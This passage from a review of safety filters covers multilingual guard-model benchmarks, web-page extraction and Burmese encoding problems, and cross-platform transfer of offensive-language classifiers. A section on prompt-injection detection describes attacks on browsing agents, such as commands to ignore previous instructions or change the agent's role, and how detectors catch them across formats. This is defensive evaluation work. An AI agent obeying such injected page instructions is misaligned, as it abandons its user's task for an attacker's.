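| Llama Guard 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| PolyGuard | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| CultureGuard | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| DynaGuard | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
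| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

DynaGuard and the two gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy as input. The other five have fixed categories of harm, so some of their English scores are probably low only because a rule fell outside those categories. Their scores in the African languages are also less impressive than they look. A filter that flagged every conversation would get an F1 of about 0.67, because about half the conversations break a rule. CultureGuard only matches that figure, and PolyGuard scores below it.

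The results for gpt-oss-safeguard are easier to interpret because the models did so well in English. The smaller model lost 12 points when only the conversation was in an African language, and another 7 when the policy was too. The larger one fell to 0.52, while the general-purpose model it was based on scored 0.65. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training tied the larger model too closely to English patterns. But at the smaller size, the safety-trained model did slightly better than its base model, so this explanation is far from established.

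Translation errors may have caused some of the drop. When everything was translated, the error rate across a selection of models was 24% in Swahili, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. Google Translate did much worse on the policies in Luganda and Nyanja than on those in Swahili, and the filtering may not have removed every damaged policy. Ewe doesn't fit this explanation, because its translations scored well but it had the highest error rate, 41%, when the policies were in English.

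UbuntuGuard's results are often better evidence against relying on transfer from other languages than against collecting more data. None of the tested models had trained on policies and conversations in African languages, so the coverage explanation predicts their poor results. Abdullahi and colleagues also released about 15,000 training items in the ten languages. Training a filter on these items and testing it on conversations written by native speakers would show much more directly whether more data closes the gap.

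### High precision can hide low recall

Llama Guard 3, a Meta guard model from 2024, seldom raises a false alarm in other languages but misses a lot of harmful content. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) ran it on two multilingual tests. On PolyGuardPrompts, which has requests in 17 languages, its precision was 95.7% and its recall 58.1%. On RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text in many languages, its precision was 95.5% and its recall 29.4%.

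Precision tends to be high when harm is common, and about three quarters of the items in RTP-LX are harmful, judging by the published figures. Precision alone is therefore weak evidence that the filter works equally well on both.

Language also doesn't account for all of the missed harm. PolyGuardPrompts consists largely of translations from the English dataset WildGuardMix. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.77 on WildGuardMix and 0.72 on PolyGuardPrompts, so it was already missing a lot in English. Its much lower recall on RTP-LX probably has more to do with the task than with language. Llama Guard 3 judges whether someone is asking a chatbot for something harmful, whereas many RTP-LX items are plain insults. HaloGuard's developers left RTP-LX out of their evaluation for this reason.

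Bai and colleagues measured the recall of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on RTP-LX at 83.2% when the label "controversial" counted as a flag and 35.4% when it did not. Their figures imply false-positive rates of about 29% and 3%, respectively. Recall also depended on this choice in English.

### Five filters in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues used the English hate-speech test HateCheck and its counterpart in ten other languages rather than translated test sets. Native speakers wrote or checked the short statements in the counterpart.

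They selected two kinds of statement. The harmless ones resemble hate speech, for example because they mention a minority, quote a hateful remark to condemn it, or contain swearing. Each language had between 882 and 973 of these, and the guard models judged at least 418 of them. The hateful statements insult a group without using slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and each language had about 140. According to the surface-form argument, many filters rely on vocabulary, and a filter that does should get both kinds wrong.

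The five filters were:

- a list of offensive words in many languages, which its makers had built partly by translating an Italian list
- a toxicity classifier trained in 14 languages, including eight of the eleven in the test
- a small version of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters
- a larger version of Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion
- PolyGuard, with 7 billion parameters and training data in all eleven languages

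Each cell below shows the percentage of harmless statements that the filter flagged, then the percentage of hateful statements that it missed.

| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 40 / 28 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
| Spanish | 37 / 63 | 56 / 29 | 49 / 19 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
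| Italian | 33 / 75 | 47 / 39 | 49 / 24 | 26 / 11 | 59 / 1 |
| Dutch | 31 / 67 | 39 / 37 | 46 / 26 | 25 / 10 | 59 / 2 |
| German | 31 / 83 | 52 / 40 | 50 / 33 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 44 / 28 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 42 / 25 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 44 / 42 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
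| Hindi in Latin letters | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

No filter kept both misses and false alarms below 20% in any language. With the word list, adding data without improving the method reduced misses but increased false alarms. The list flagged more harmless statements in English and Mandarin, where it recognised the most words, than in other languages, and it missed all the hateful statements in Arabic. When Sabadin and colleagues put very common words back into the English list, misses fell from 61% to 46% but false alarms rose from 53% to 70%.

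PolyGuard missed very few hateful statements in nine of the languages, but only because it flagged so many statements overall. In Arabic, it had its highest false-positive rate, 69%, and also missed 16% of the hateful statements, nearly three times its miss rate in any other language except Hindi.

Error rates depend partly on the threshold, so Sabadin and colleagues also calculated each filter's AUC. They compared this with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of a person's accuracy on hateful statements and their accuracy on harmless ones.

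| Languages | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other nine | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger guard models did much better in nine languages but barely better than guessing in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Native speakers could tell hateful statements from harmless ones in both, so the statements were not hopelessly ambiguous. The filters did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of filter and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless statements as hateful.

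A lack of training data is a less convincing explanation for the Arabic results. Arabic has a great deal of text online, and PolyGuard's training data included safety examples in it. Chance exaggerates the gap between the best and worst of eleven languages, but it can't explain why the larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of hateful statements in Arabic and 9% in English. The training examples, many of them translated, may have contained too little of the indirect hostility in the test. These results don't show whether the filters lacked the right kind of data or learned to react to the wrong features.

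By contrast, HaloGuard missed only 2.0% of harmful requests to a chatbot in Arabic, Persian and Urdu, and its false-positive rate was about the same as in English. The results don't conflict, because HaloGuard is a different filter doing a different job. But a developer who tested only translated requests could easily conclude that Arabic was no longer a problem.

Developers built all three guard models to judge requests to an AI system, not to moderate hate speech, so their error rates in this test are probably worse than they would be in normal use. That doesn't explain why the models did so much worse on Arabic and romanised Hindi than on Polish. The hateful statements in each language come from only about 20 sentence templates and aren't translations of each other, so some languages may have harder ones. Sabadin and colleagues have ties to a safety company, but they did not test its products,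 and they published their code and the filters' individual verdicts so others can check the results.

### Romanised and mixed-language text

Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, especially in informal messages. Translated datasets tend to leave this out. HaloGuard's developers told their translation models to write Hindi only in Devanagari, its standard script, and Google Translate also normally produces Devanagari. A filter can therefore have thousands of Hindi examples and none in the form that a teenager uses in a chat. (Burmese has a related difficulty, because people have stored its letters in two incompatible ways.)

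The word list in the eleven-language test flagged no romanised Hindi because its Hindi entries were in Devanagari. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless statements in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed between 40% and 77% of the hateful ones. Their low false-alarm rates therefore don't show that they worked best for Hindi speakers.

A filter can learn something about romanised Hindi, so the script doesn't make this result unavoidable. The toxicity classifier, an older type of model, missed only 19% of the hateful statements in romanised Hindi. It also flagged 58% of the harmless ones, but its AUC of 0.64 was higher than any guard model's and its own best in any language. For this form of writing, a modest number of well-chosen examples might help more than another large set of translations.

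Mixed-language text is another gap. People who speak several languages often switch between them within a sentence, but a program that translates whole sentences from English into Tamil is unlikely to produce a mixture of the two. LionGuard 2's builders instead trained it on the mixed language that people in Singapore use. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, it outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 tests.

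### Separate thresholds for each language

A filter's scores may not mean the same thing in every language. In the eleven-language test, the toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless statement was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 in both languages, the classifier missed more of the hateful statements in French (54%, compared with 25% in Portuguese) but flagged more of the harmless ones in Portuguese (58%, compared with 42% in French).

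One solution is to give each language its own threshold. The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual language model from Switzerland, did this when they filtered its training data. They scored documents in nine languages for toxicity and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each language, which prevents a language with generally high scores from losing far more text than the others.

But a fixed quota assumes that about 5% of the documents in every language are toxic. In a hypothetical example, three languages have a million documents each, and a classifier ranks every toxic document above every harmless one.

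| True share of toxic documents | Toxic documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Toxic documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

Most of the documents removed in the first language are harmless, while half the toxic documents in the third remain. The classifier ranks documents perfectly in both languages, so a better classifier would not help. In general, if a share r of the documents is toxic and the quota is q, recall is at most q/r when r is larger than q, and precision is at most r/q when r is smaller.

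The true rate of abuse probably differs between languages, because their text comes from different sources. A collection made up mostly of Bible translations and encyclopedia articles is likely to contain less abuse than one full of forum posts. With a fixed quota, the developer would still remove 5% of the first collection, and the passages with the highest scores might be Bible stories about massacres.

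A quota also depends on the classifier ranking toxic documents above harmless ones. If it ranks them no better than chance, removing the top 5% of documents removes only about 5% of the toxic ones. In the language where 10% of documents are toxic, that would be about 5,000 of the 100,000 toxic documents. The guard models in the eleven-language test had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.59 for Arabic and romanised Hindi, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, so a separate threshold would do little for either.

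Where the ranking is good, a developer can use a sample labelled by native speakers to set the threshold for each language, aiming for the same false-positive rate in all of them. This takes far fewer examples than training does. For example, if a filter flags 10 of 200 harmless Polish messages, its false-positive rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. A sample of this size is enough to detect a rate like the 68.5% that HaloGuard's developers found in South Asian languages, but not to distinguish 4% from 6%.

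## Does a page's markup, text encoding or format change what a filter catches?

Before a filter judges a page, other software usually converts the HTML into something shorter, because HTML is mostly layout code. Errors in this conversion can remove or garble harmful text. In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 7,887 pages whose HTML averaged 44,706 tokens and whose main text averaged 2,304.

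### From HTML to filter input

Suppose a Russian angling club built its website in 1999. Its front page has a menu on the left, an article about pike in the middle and a guestbook at the bottom, where one member has threatened another.

A web server sends this page as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and the converting program uses an encoding to match the numbers to letters. The number 233 is й in Windows-1251, an old Russian encoding, but é in the Western European equivalent. If the page doesn't declare its encoding and the program uses the Western European one, the Russian word for hello, привет, becomes ïðèâåò. The same error would garble the threat, and a filter trained on Russian would probably not recognise it.

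The program then arranges the page's elements in a tree, and an extractor keeps the parts that look like main text. The extractor should drop the menu, but it may also drop the guestbook.

A page can be converted into several formats. Plain text has only the words, while Markdown adds marks for headings, lists and links. An accessibility tree also includes buttons, form fields and image descriptions. A screenshot includes words inside pictures, which the other formats usually lack, but leaves out text that the page hides from visitors.

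Text that the extractor drops matters most when it still reaches a person or an AI agent. A developer who filters training data normally trains the model on the same extracted text, so a dropped threat never reaches the model. The filter can still make mistakes if the extractor drops context, such as a heading that introduces a list of threats as examples to report. On a social network or in a browser, however, people see the whole page while the filter gets only the extracted text. An AI agent that works from screenshots could likewise follow an instruction in an image that a text filter never received.

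### How extractors choose the main text

The largest public training datasets use either the plain text that Common Crawl supplies or extractors with hand-written rules, according to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026). One extractor, jusText, cuts a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, its proportion of links and its number of common words such as "the". These measures help separate menus, which are short and consist of links, from article paragraphs, which are long and full of common words. Trafilatura combines more rules and is designed to keep lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse is fast because it applies simple rules about tags and text patterns.

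These rules work better for articles than for abusive messages. A threat such as "I know where you park" is about as short as a menu item, so a rule that favors longer text counts against it.

A rule based on common words also needs the right word list for each language. *Cleaner Pretraining Corpus Curation with Neural Web Scraping* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested extractors in ten languages, using F1 to measure how well the extracted text matched the real main text. Trafilatura scored between 0.53 and 0.67 in all ten. jusText scored 0.22 in English but 0.03 or less in seven languages, including Spanish, Polish and Japanese. Xu and colleagues may have run jusText with an English word list for every language, although its score of 0.43 in German doesn't fit that explanation. A filter given jusText's Spanish output would have had almost nothing to judge.

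In the 1990s, designers used tables to position the parts of a page, with the menu in one cell and the article in the next. An extractor that treats each table as a single unit has to keep or drop the menu and article together. Li and colleagues observed that jusText generally removes tables and that Trafilatura can lose the contents of cells. If these extractors handle layout tables the same way, they could lose most of the angling club's page. Layout tables are still in use, and Ma and colleagues gave their extractor special rules for splitting them. In a part of their test set rich in tables, code and formulas, 28 of the 179 pages with tables used them for layout.

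Newer pages often have tags that identify headers and sidebars, so an extractor can drop those parts. A page from 1999 has no such tags, and its author may have used the existing ones in unusual ways. Xu and colleagues describe a college course page on electrical engineering whose headings were tagged as paragraphs. People could read the page easily, but the extractor Trafilatura lost much of its text. NeuScraper, a small neural network that Xu and colleagues built to judge each block by its words and position, kept most of the text. They chose this example to demonstrate their tool's strengths, so although it illustrates how such a failure happens, it isn't evidence of how common the failure is.

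On 19,013 English pages, NeuScraper kept 87% of the main-text blocks, compared with 56% for Trafilatura and 13% for jusText. The comparison favours NeuScraper, because its training labels came from the same search engine as the test labels. A basic converter kept 99.9%, but about 59% of its output was menus, adverts and other clutter. Someone looking for threats might still prefer the basic converter, because a filter can't check a guestbook that the extraction tool has removed. The extra text would take longer to process and could cause more false alarms.

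Using a language model as the extractor also seems to help on forums. Ma and colleagues trained a small one to label each block of a page as main text or clutter. On forum and question-and-answer pages, it scored 0.77 for matching the correct text, against 0.58 for Trafilatura. On an older collection of tests, its overall lead was only 0.80 to 0.78. To reduce computation, they run the model on one page from each group of similarly built pages and turn its decisions into rules for the rest, so only 0.4% of Common Crawl's pages need the model. A hand-built homepage may have no similar pages, in which case this method would save no computation.

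### How much the choice of extractor matters

Li and colleagues ran the same web pages through three text extractors, Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, then applied the same quality filters to each version and removed duplicates. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one. On about 27% of the sites with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor supplied 60% or more of those pages. Language models trained on each version did about equally well on general English tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not notice the difference.

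The 61% figure doesn't mean that extractors lost the text of most pages, because the quality filter kept only about the top 11%, and a small change in a page's text could move it across the cutoff. Removing duplicates also keeps only one page from each group of similar pages, and the page kept can differ between versions. This effect seems small, because removing duplicates again from the combined collection reduced its text by only 7% to 8%.

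Li and colleagues studied English training data, so any effect on safety filters is an inference, but it is plausible because safety filters also have cutoffs. For example, a document might have just enough blocklisted terms to be sent to O'Brien and colleagues' classifier. If the extractor drops a table containing one of those terms, the rest of the document goes into the training data without the classifier checking it.

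To test the effect of old markup directly, researchers could put the same harmful and harmless texts into modern pages and 1990s table layouts, then run both versions through the same extractor and filter. Any difference in recall or false alarms would come from the markup.

### Burmese text in two encodings

In Myanmar, an encoding problem affected most of what people wrote online. Unicode, the international standard, gives every character a number called a code point. Many Burmese signs change shape depending on the letters around them, and early versions of Windows couldn't select the right shape automatically. So font designers gave each shape its own code point, as Frontier Myanmar's *Battle of the fonts* explains. To write the word *myo*, a typist had to choose among eight versions of one sign and three of another.

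Zawgyi became the most widely used of these fonts. After Cyclone Nargis in 2008, telecommunications operators needed to get information out quickly and used the most convenient font they had, according to an interview in Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode*. Zawgyi uses about twice as many code points for Burmese as Unicode does. The extra ones come from those that Unicode reserves for Shan, Mon, Karen and other languages of Myanmar, so nobody can write those languages in Zawgyi.

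Zawgyi and Unicode use the same code points, so software can decode a Zawgyi page as Unicode without an error message. The table shows the first four code points of the Burmese name for Myanmar, which Google staff used as a test query in their presentation *Fixing Burmese* (Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, 2018).

| Position | Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1019, the letter *ma* | 103B, the *ra* sign |
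| 2 | 103C, the *ra* sign | 1019, the letter *ma* |
| 3 | 1014, the letter *na* | 1014, the letter *na* |
| 4 | 103A, a mark that removes the vowel | 1039, the same mark |

Burmese text looks the same on screen in Zawgyi and Unicode if each is shown in the right font, but the underlying codes differ. In Unicode, 103B is the sign *ya* rather than the sign it represents in Zawgyi, and 1039 is an instruction to stack the next letter underneath. A word list that contains an insult in Unicode would therefore miss the same insult in Zawgyi. Adding one Zawgyi spelling might not be enough, because typists can enter some vowels before or after the consonant and the result looks the same.

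Su reported in *Update on Myanmar*, a 2018 Facebook statement, that over 90% of phones in the country used the Zawgyi text encoding. Carr and colleagues found that 79% of Burmese Google searches in mid-2017 were clearly in Zawgyi and only 1% clearly in Unicode, with the rest uncertain. At that time, searching for the country's name returned about 3 million results in Unicode and 100,000 in Zawgyi. Most Burmese posts would therefore have contained spellings unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on Unicode text, even one that handled Burmese well in Unicode.

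### Detecting and converting Zawgyi

Facebook converted the text instead of training its classifiers on both encodings. In Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion*, from September 2019, the company explains that about a year earlier it had begun to detect Zawgyi and turn all content into Unicode before its classifiers for hate speech and other violations read it. (Facebook's wider failures in Myanmar went well beyond fonts.)

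Zawgyi is hard to detect because some strings are valid in both Zawgyi and Unicode. Google and Facebook first used hand-written rules to tell them apart. Google's rules, meant to improve search for Burmese speakers, often mistook Mon and Shan text for Zawgyi. The conversion then garbled documents that had been correct, which made search worse for speakers of these smaller languages.

Both companies moved to Google's *Myanmar Tools* (2017), a free library. Its detector has learned from web pages how often each character follows another in Unicode text and in Zawgyi text. For a new string, it adds up the evidence from each pair of neighbouring characters:

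score = sum over pairs of [log P(pair in Unicode) − log P(pair in Zawgyi)]

probability of Zawgyi = 1 / (1 + e^score)

Here P is the probability that the second character follows the first, and the logarithms are natural. A pair that is 20 times as likely in Zawgyi contributes about −3, which on its own gives a 95% probability that the text is Zawgyi. Pairs that are equally likely in both encodings contribute nothing, so a string of only such pairs gets 50%. A longer string provides more evidence. One Zawgyi example in Carr and colleagues' presentation scores −24, which makes Zawgyi practically certain.

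If the probability is above a threshold, a set of rules rewrites the string. In the example above, the rules would change 103B to 103C, move it after the letter *ma*, and change 1039 to 103A. The classifier then receives the spelling it was trained on.

Setting the Zawgyi detector's threshold, like setting a safety filter's, means balancing false positives against misses. Google suggests 0.95 for automatic conversion, which wrongly flags fewer than 1% of Unicode strings. Where missing Zawgyi would be worse than wrongly flagging Unicode, it suggests 0.05, which misses fewer than 1% of Zawgyi strings. Short strings are the hardest to classify, and Facebook notes that comments and messages are often very short. It trained its own version of the detector on public Facebook posts because people write more briefly and less formally there than on web pages. Distribution shift can therefore affect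 the software that prepares text for a filter as well as the filter itself.

Many uncertain cases don't matter, because conversion leaves the string unchanged. Carr and colleagues found that only 3% of searches were both uncertain and changed by conversion, and Google could search for both versions of those. A safety filter could similarly score both versions of an uncertain comment and use the higher score, though this might add some false alarms.

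Neither of Facebook's statements gives the classifiers' error rates with and without conversion, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Su reports that Facebook proactively found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of 2018, up from 13% in late 2017. Most or all of that increase came before the change described in 2019, and Facebook was also adding staff and improving its detection in other ways. The percentages also cover only posts that Facebook removed, so they don't measure how many it missed.

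Myanmar officially switched to Unicode in October 2019, but old text in the Zawgyi encoding remains online. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019) reports both encodings in Burmese text from Common Crawl. *MADLAD-400* (2023), which describes a multilingual training dataset, reports that a large fraction of online text in the Myanmar script was in Zawgyi. Documents with a more than 50% probability of being in Zawgyi were converted to Unicode for the dataset. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) notes that Zawgyi text may still be present in raw web data. A petition update by Saw Aung Myin (July 2025) reported that Facebook had stopped converting posts automatically for readers. The update doesn't mention Facebook's classifiers, which could still receive converted text.

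Other languages have similar fonts. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) describes a page that stores the Ewe word *ladjesowo* as "172is4wo" and needs a special font to display it correctly. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) mentions Kruti Dev, a font for Hindi and other languages in the Devanagari script. In Kruti Dev, the Hindi word for Hindi is stored as "fgUnh". Such text is harder for a filter than ordinary romanised Hindi because the Latin letters don't represent the sounds. Training the filter on more romanised Hindi wouldn't help, but converting the text to standard Devanagari would. A screenshot of the page in the correct font would also avoid the problem, provided the filter can read Devanagari in images.

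### Prompt injections in four views of a page

A page's format can affect a filter's verdict even when conversion preserves every harmful word. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on 18,350 pages, half of them attacked and half clean copies of the same pages. The study produced each page as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and used software to check that the injected text was present in all four.

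They also trained two small detectors, both called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for the text formats and one for screenshots. The other models in the table worked from written instructions. Each cell gives the F1 score, then the false-positive rate.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.983 / 1.4% | 0.933 / 7.4% | 0.930 / 5.8% | 0.933 / 6.1% |
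| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916 / 14.3% | 0.913 / 15.1% | 0.916 / 13.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865 / 4.0% | 0.849 / 3.8% | 0.844 / 4.8% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.800 / 45.9% | 0.795 / 33.3% | 0.832 / 26.4% | 0.787 / 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.780 / 48.4% | 0.718 / 28.8% | 0.784 / 39.5% | 0.375 / 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.722 / 30.3% | 0.701 / 14.8% | 0.706 / 35.0% | Not tested |

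GPT-6 Astra did about equally well on all three text formats, so the differences between them matter little for a capable model. Weaker models' results varied more. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell by half on screenshots, where it missed about three quarters of the attacks, judging by its figures.

BrowseSafe-Guard did clearly better on HTML than on Markdown or the accessibility tree. The gap looks larger at a stricter threshold, where its false-positive rate was about 1% in each text format. Based on the published scores, it then missed about 3% of attacks in HTML and 17% in each of the other two formats. The detector may make good use of information that only HTML contains, such as the tags around a sentence. It may also have learned to recognise traces of how Chen and colleagues inserted the injections, which would not help on real pages. GPT-6 Astra had no similar advantage on HTML, but it was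 not trained on these pages, so its result is consistent with either explanation.

In Markdown, recall fell by only about 4 points for explicit commands for the agent to ignore its previous instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for three other kinds of attack, including attempts to change the agent's role or preferences. This fits the surface-form explanation, since a detector can recognise a stock phrase in any format but may need more context to recognise a less obvious attack. Part of the fall may instead be due to truncation. Chen and colleagues cut Markdown pages off at 40,000 characters for the models that worked from instructions, so some of those models may never have received an injection near the end of a long page.

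The same model also caught different attacks in different formats. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single format, and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text formats counted. Chen and colleagues don't report the false-positive rate of this combination. It flags every clean page that any one format flags, so its rate must be between about 35%, the highest of the three separate rates, and 80%, their sum. If false alarms in the three formats were independent, the rate would be 61%. They probably overlap more than that, because the same suspicious-looking sentence appears in each format, so the true rate is likely to be between 35% and 61%.

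Suppose an agent visits 1,000 pages and 10 contain an attack. Combining the formats would catch about 9 attacks instead of 7, but would also flag roughly 350 to 610 of the 990 harmless pages, too many for the agent to be usable. A more accurate detector would raise fewer false alarms with the same method. Combining formats raised DeepSeek V3.1's recall by 9.4 points, and the same calculation gives a combined false-positive rate of 17% to 36%, which is still high. BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 98% of attacks using HTML alone, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, so on this test a better detector helped far more than extra formats.

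These scores leave out attacks that disappear during conversion, because Chen and colleagues kept only pages on which the injection appeared in every format. If an injection was missing from one, they moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again, up to three times. About 30% of the pages based on real attacks still failed, although some failed because a check judged the clean copy to be malicious. In ordinary use, an injection may be missing from the format the filter checks, so the filter needs to check at least the format that the agent reads, even if it scores better on another.

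## Do filters trained on large platforms work on small ones?

A filter can misjudge a post from a community with its own slang and rules, even when it receives the full text in a language it handles well. Researchers have mostly studied this by training a filter on posts from one large platform and testing it on posts from another. Scores often fall a long way, although part of the fall occurs because people labelled the two sets of posts differently. There is much less evidence from small services.

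### What changes between platforms

Platforms define harm differently. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, compare the definitions used in several collections of labelled posts. Hate speech requires an attack on a group, whereas toxicity in games covers any disruptive behaviour, so a player who repeatedly mocks a teammate's aim may be toxic without using hate speech. A platform's business also affects its rules. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoPE* that a company funded by advertising may restrict whatever puts advertisers off, while a community-run site may care more about whether its members feel welcome.

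Slang is especially hard for simple filters. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, many of which use a keyword bot. The bot removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here" because the word was on a list of racist terms, and a human moderator restored it. Elsewhere it removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a filter for a banned topic. In political communities, the bot removed comments by people who called themselves idiots, but the moderators there rarely objected.

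Message length also matters. A three-word reply in a game chat may be meaningless without the message before it, while a long post may exceed a filter's input limit. One Chinese classifier discussed below takes at most 128 tokens, or roughly 126 characters, so it would not process an insult at the end of an essay.

The share of harmful posts also varies, and precision varies with it, as in phishing detection. Suppose a filter with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate checks 10,000 posts on each of three servers.

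| Harmful share | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 24 | About 500 | 5% |
| 12% | 960 | 440 | 69% |
| 80.7% | 6,456 | About 100 | 99% |

The filter is invented, but the shares of toxic posts come from Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022), who measured toxicity on small social media servers in *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*. The lowest and highest shares are from individual servers, and 12% is the share across all 30 servers in the study. On the first server, a moderator reviewing flagged posts would find about 20 harmless ones for every harmful one. The last server is for adult content, and Perspective API rated most of its posts as toxic because they were about sex. Its members presumably disagree with those ratings, so the 99% is precision by Perspective's definition of toxicity and is little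 evidence of whether the filter would suit them.

### From one large platform to another

*Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (Ren, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. The researchers trained a classifier on about 26,000 comments from COLD, a public dataset covering race, gender and region. The comments came from Weibo, a microblogging site, and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The researchers then tested the classifier on 500 newly labelled comments from each of four platforms. COLD does not cover two of these platforms, Tieba (a collection of forums) and Xiaohongshu (a lifestyle app).

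They also measured how much each platform's comments differed from COLD, by training another program to identify which collection a comment came from. The distance runs from 0, if the program does no better than chance, to 2, if it is always right. The false-positive rates in the table are derived from their published figures.

| Test comments | Distance from COLD | Offensive comments that are implicit | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
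|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD's own test set | Not measured | Not measured | 88% | 23% | 0.79 |
| Zhihu | 0.96 | 62% | 53% | 31% | 0.56 |
| Tieba | 1.32 | 51% | 49% | 31% | 0.55 |
| Weibo | 1.67 | 51% | 34% | 11% | 0.43 |
| Xiaohongshu | 1.69 | 86% | 14% | 9% | 0.22 |

The classifier missed 144 of the 168 offensive comments on Xiaohongshu. Recall fell as distance from COLD rose, as the coverage explanation predicts. But recall was more than twice as high on Weibo as on Xiaohongshu, even though the two were almost equally distant from COLD. A likely reason is that most of the offensive comments on Xiaohongshu were implicit, using sarcasm or metaphor without abusive words, which fits the surface-form explanation. One implicit comment that the classifier missed, from Weibo, asked why someone who was going to die eventually didn't carry a coffin around every day.

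F1 also fell by 0.36 on Weibo, which had supplied some of the training data, so an unfamiliar platform can't explain the whole drop. The new Weibo comments probably came from a different period and covered different topics, and different people had labelled them. These labellers agreed on 92.5% of the Zhihu comments but only 62.5% of the Tieba ones. When Ren and colleagues checked 192 cases where the classifier and the label differed, they judged that the classifier was wrong in 59%, the label was wrong in 18% and the rest were borderline. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) notes that researchers still can't calculate how much each cause contributes to such drops.

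Ren and colleagues found that the classifier improved after further training on 320 comments from the four platforms, chosen from those it had got wrong. Recall on Xiaohongshu rose from 14% to 49%, but the false-positive rate rose from 9% to 30%, so some of the gain came from flagging more comments. Training on 320 random comments instead reduced the classifier's average F1 across the platforms from 0.44 to 0.37.

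The work involves labelling more than the 320 comments, because someone has to label comments to find the classifier's errors. The researchers wanted 50 false alarms and 50 misses from each platform. At the error rates in the Xiaohongshu test, finding that many would require labelling about 250 comments from that platform alone.

Filters for some kinds of harm seem to transfer better. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes violence detectors trained on YouTube data and tested on posts from three other platforms, and detectors trained on those posts and tested on YouTube data. Both did only slightly worse than on the data they were trained for, but the result is uncertain because one of the two datasets had few violent examples. People may word threats of violence more similarly across platforms than they word insults.

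All of these platforms have very large audiences. The tests show that a filter can perform much worse on a platform it wasn't trained on, but a small forum might be more or less similar to the training data than Xiaohongshu is.

### Small servers that share posts

Better evidence on small services comes from the fediverse, a network of thousands of independently run social media servers that exchange posts, so users can follow people on other servers. Each server's administrator decides what to allow. Mastodon is the best-known software for running a server, and Pleroma is a similar program.

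Bin Zia and colleagues collected 9.9 million posts from the 30 Pleroma servers with the most posts and used Perspective to label them for toxicity. On 26 of the 30, most toxic posts came from other servers. An administrator therefore needs a filter that can handle the language of communities they may never have visited.

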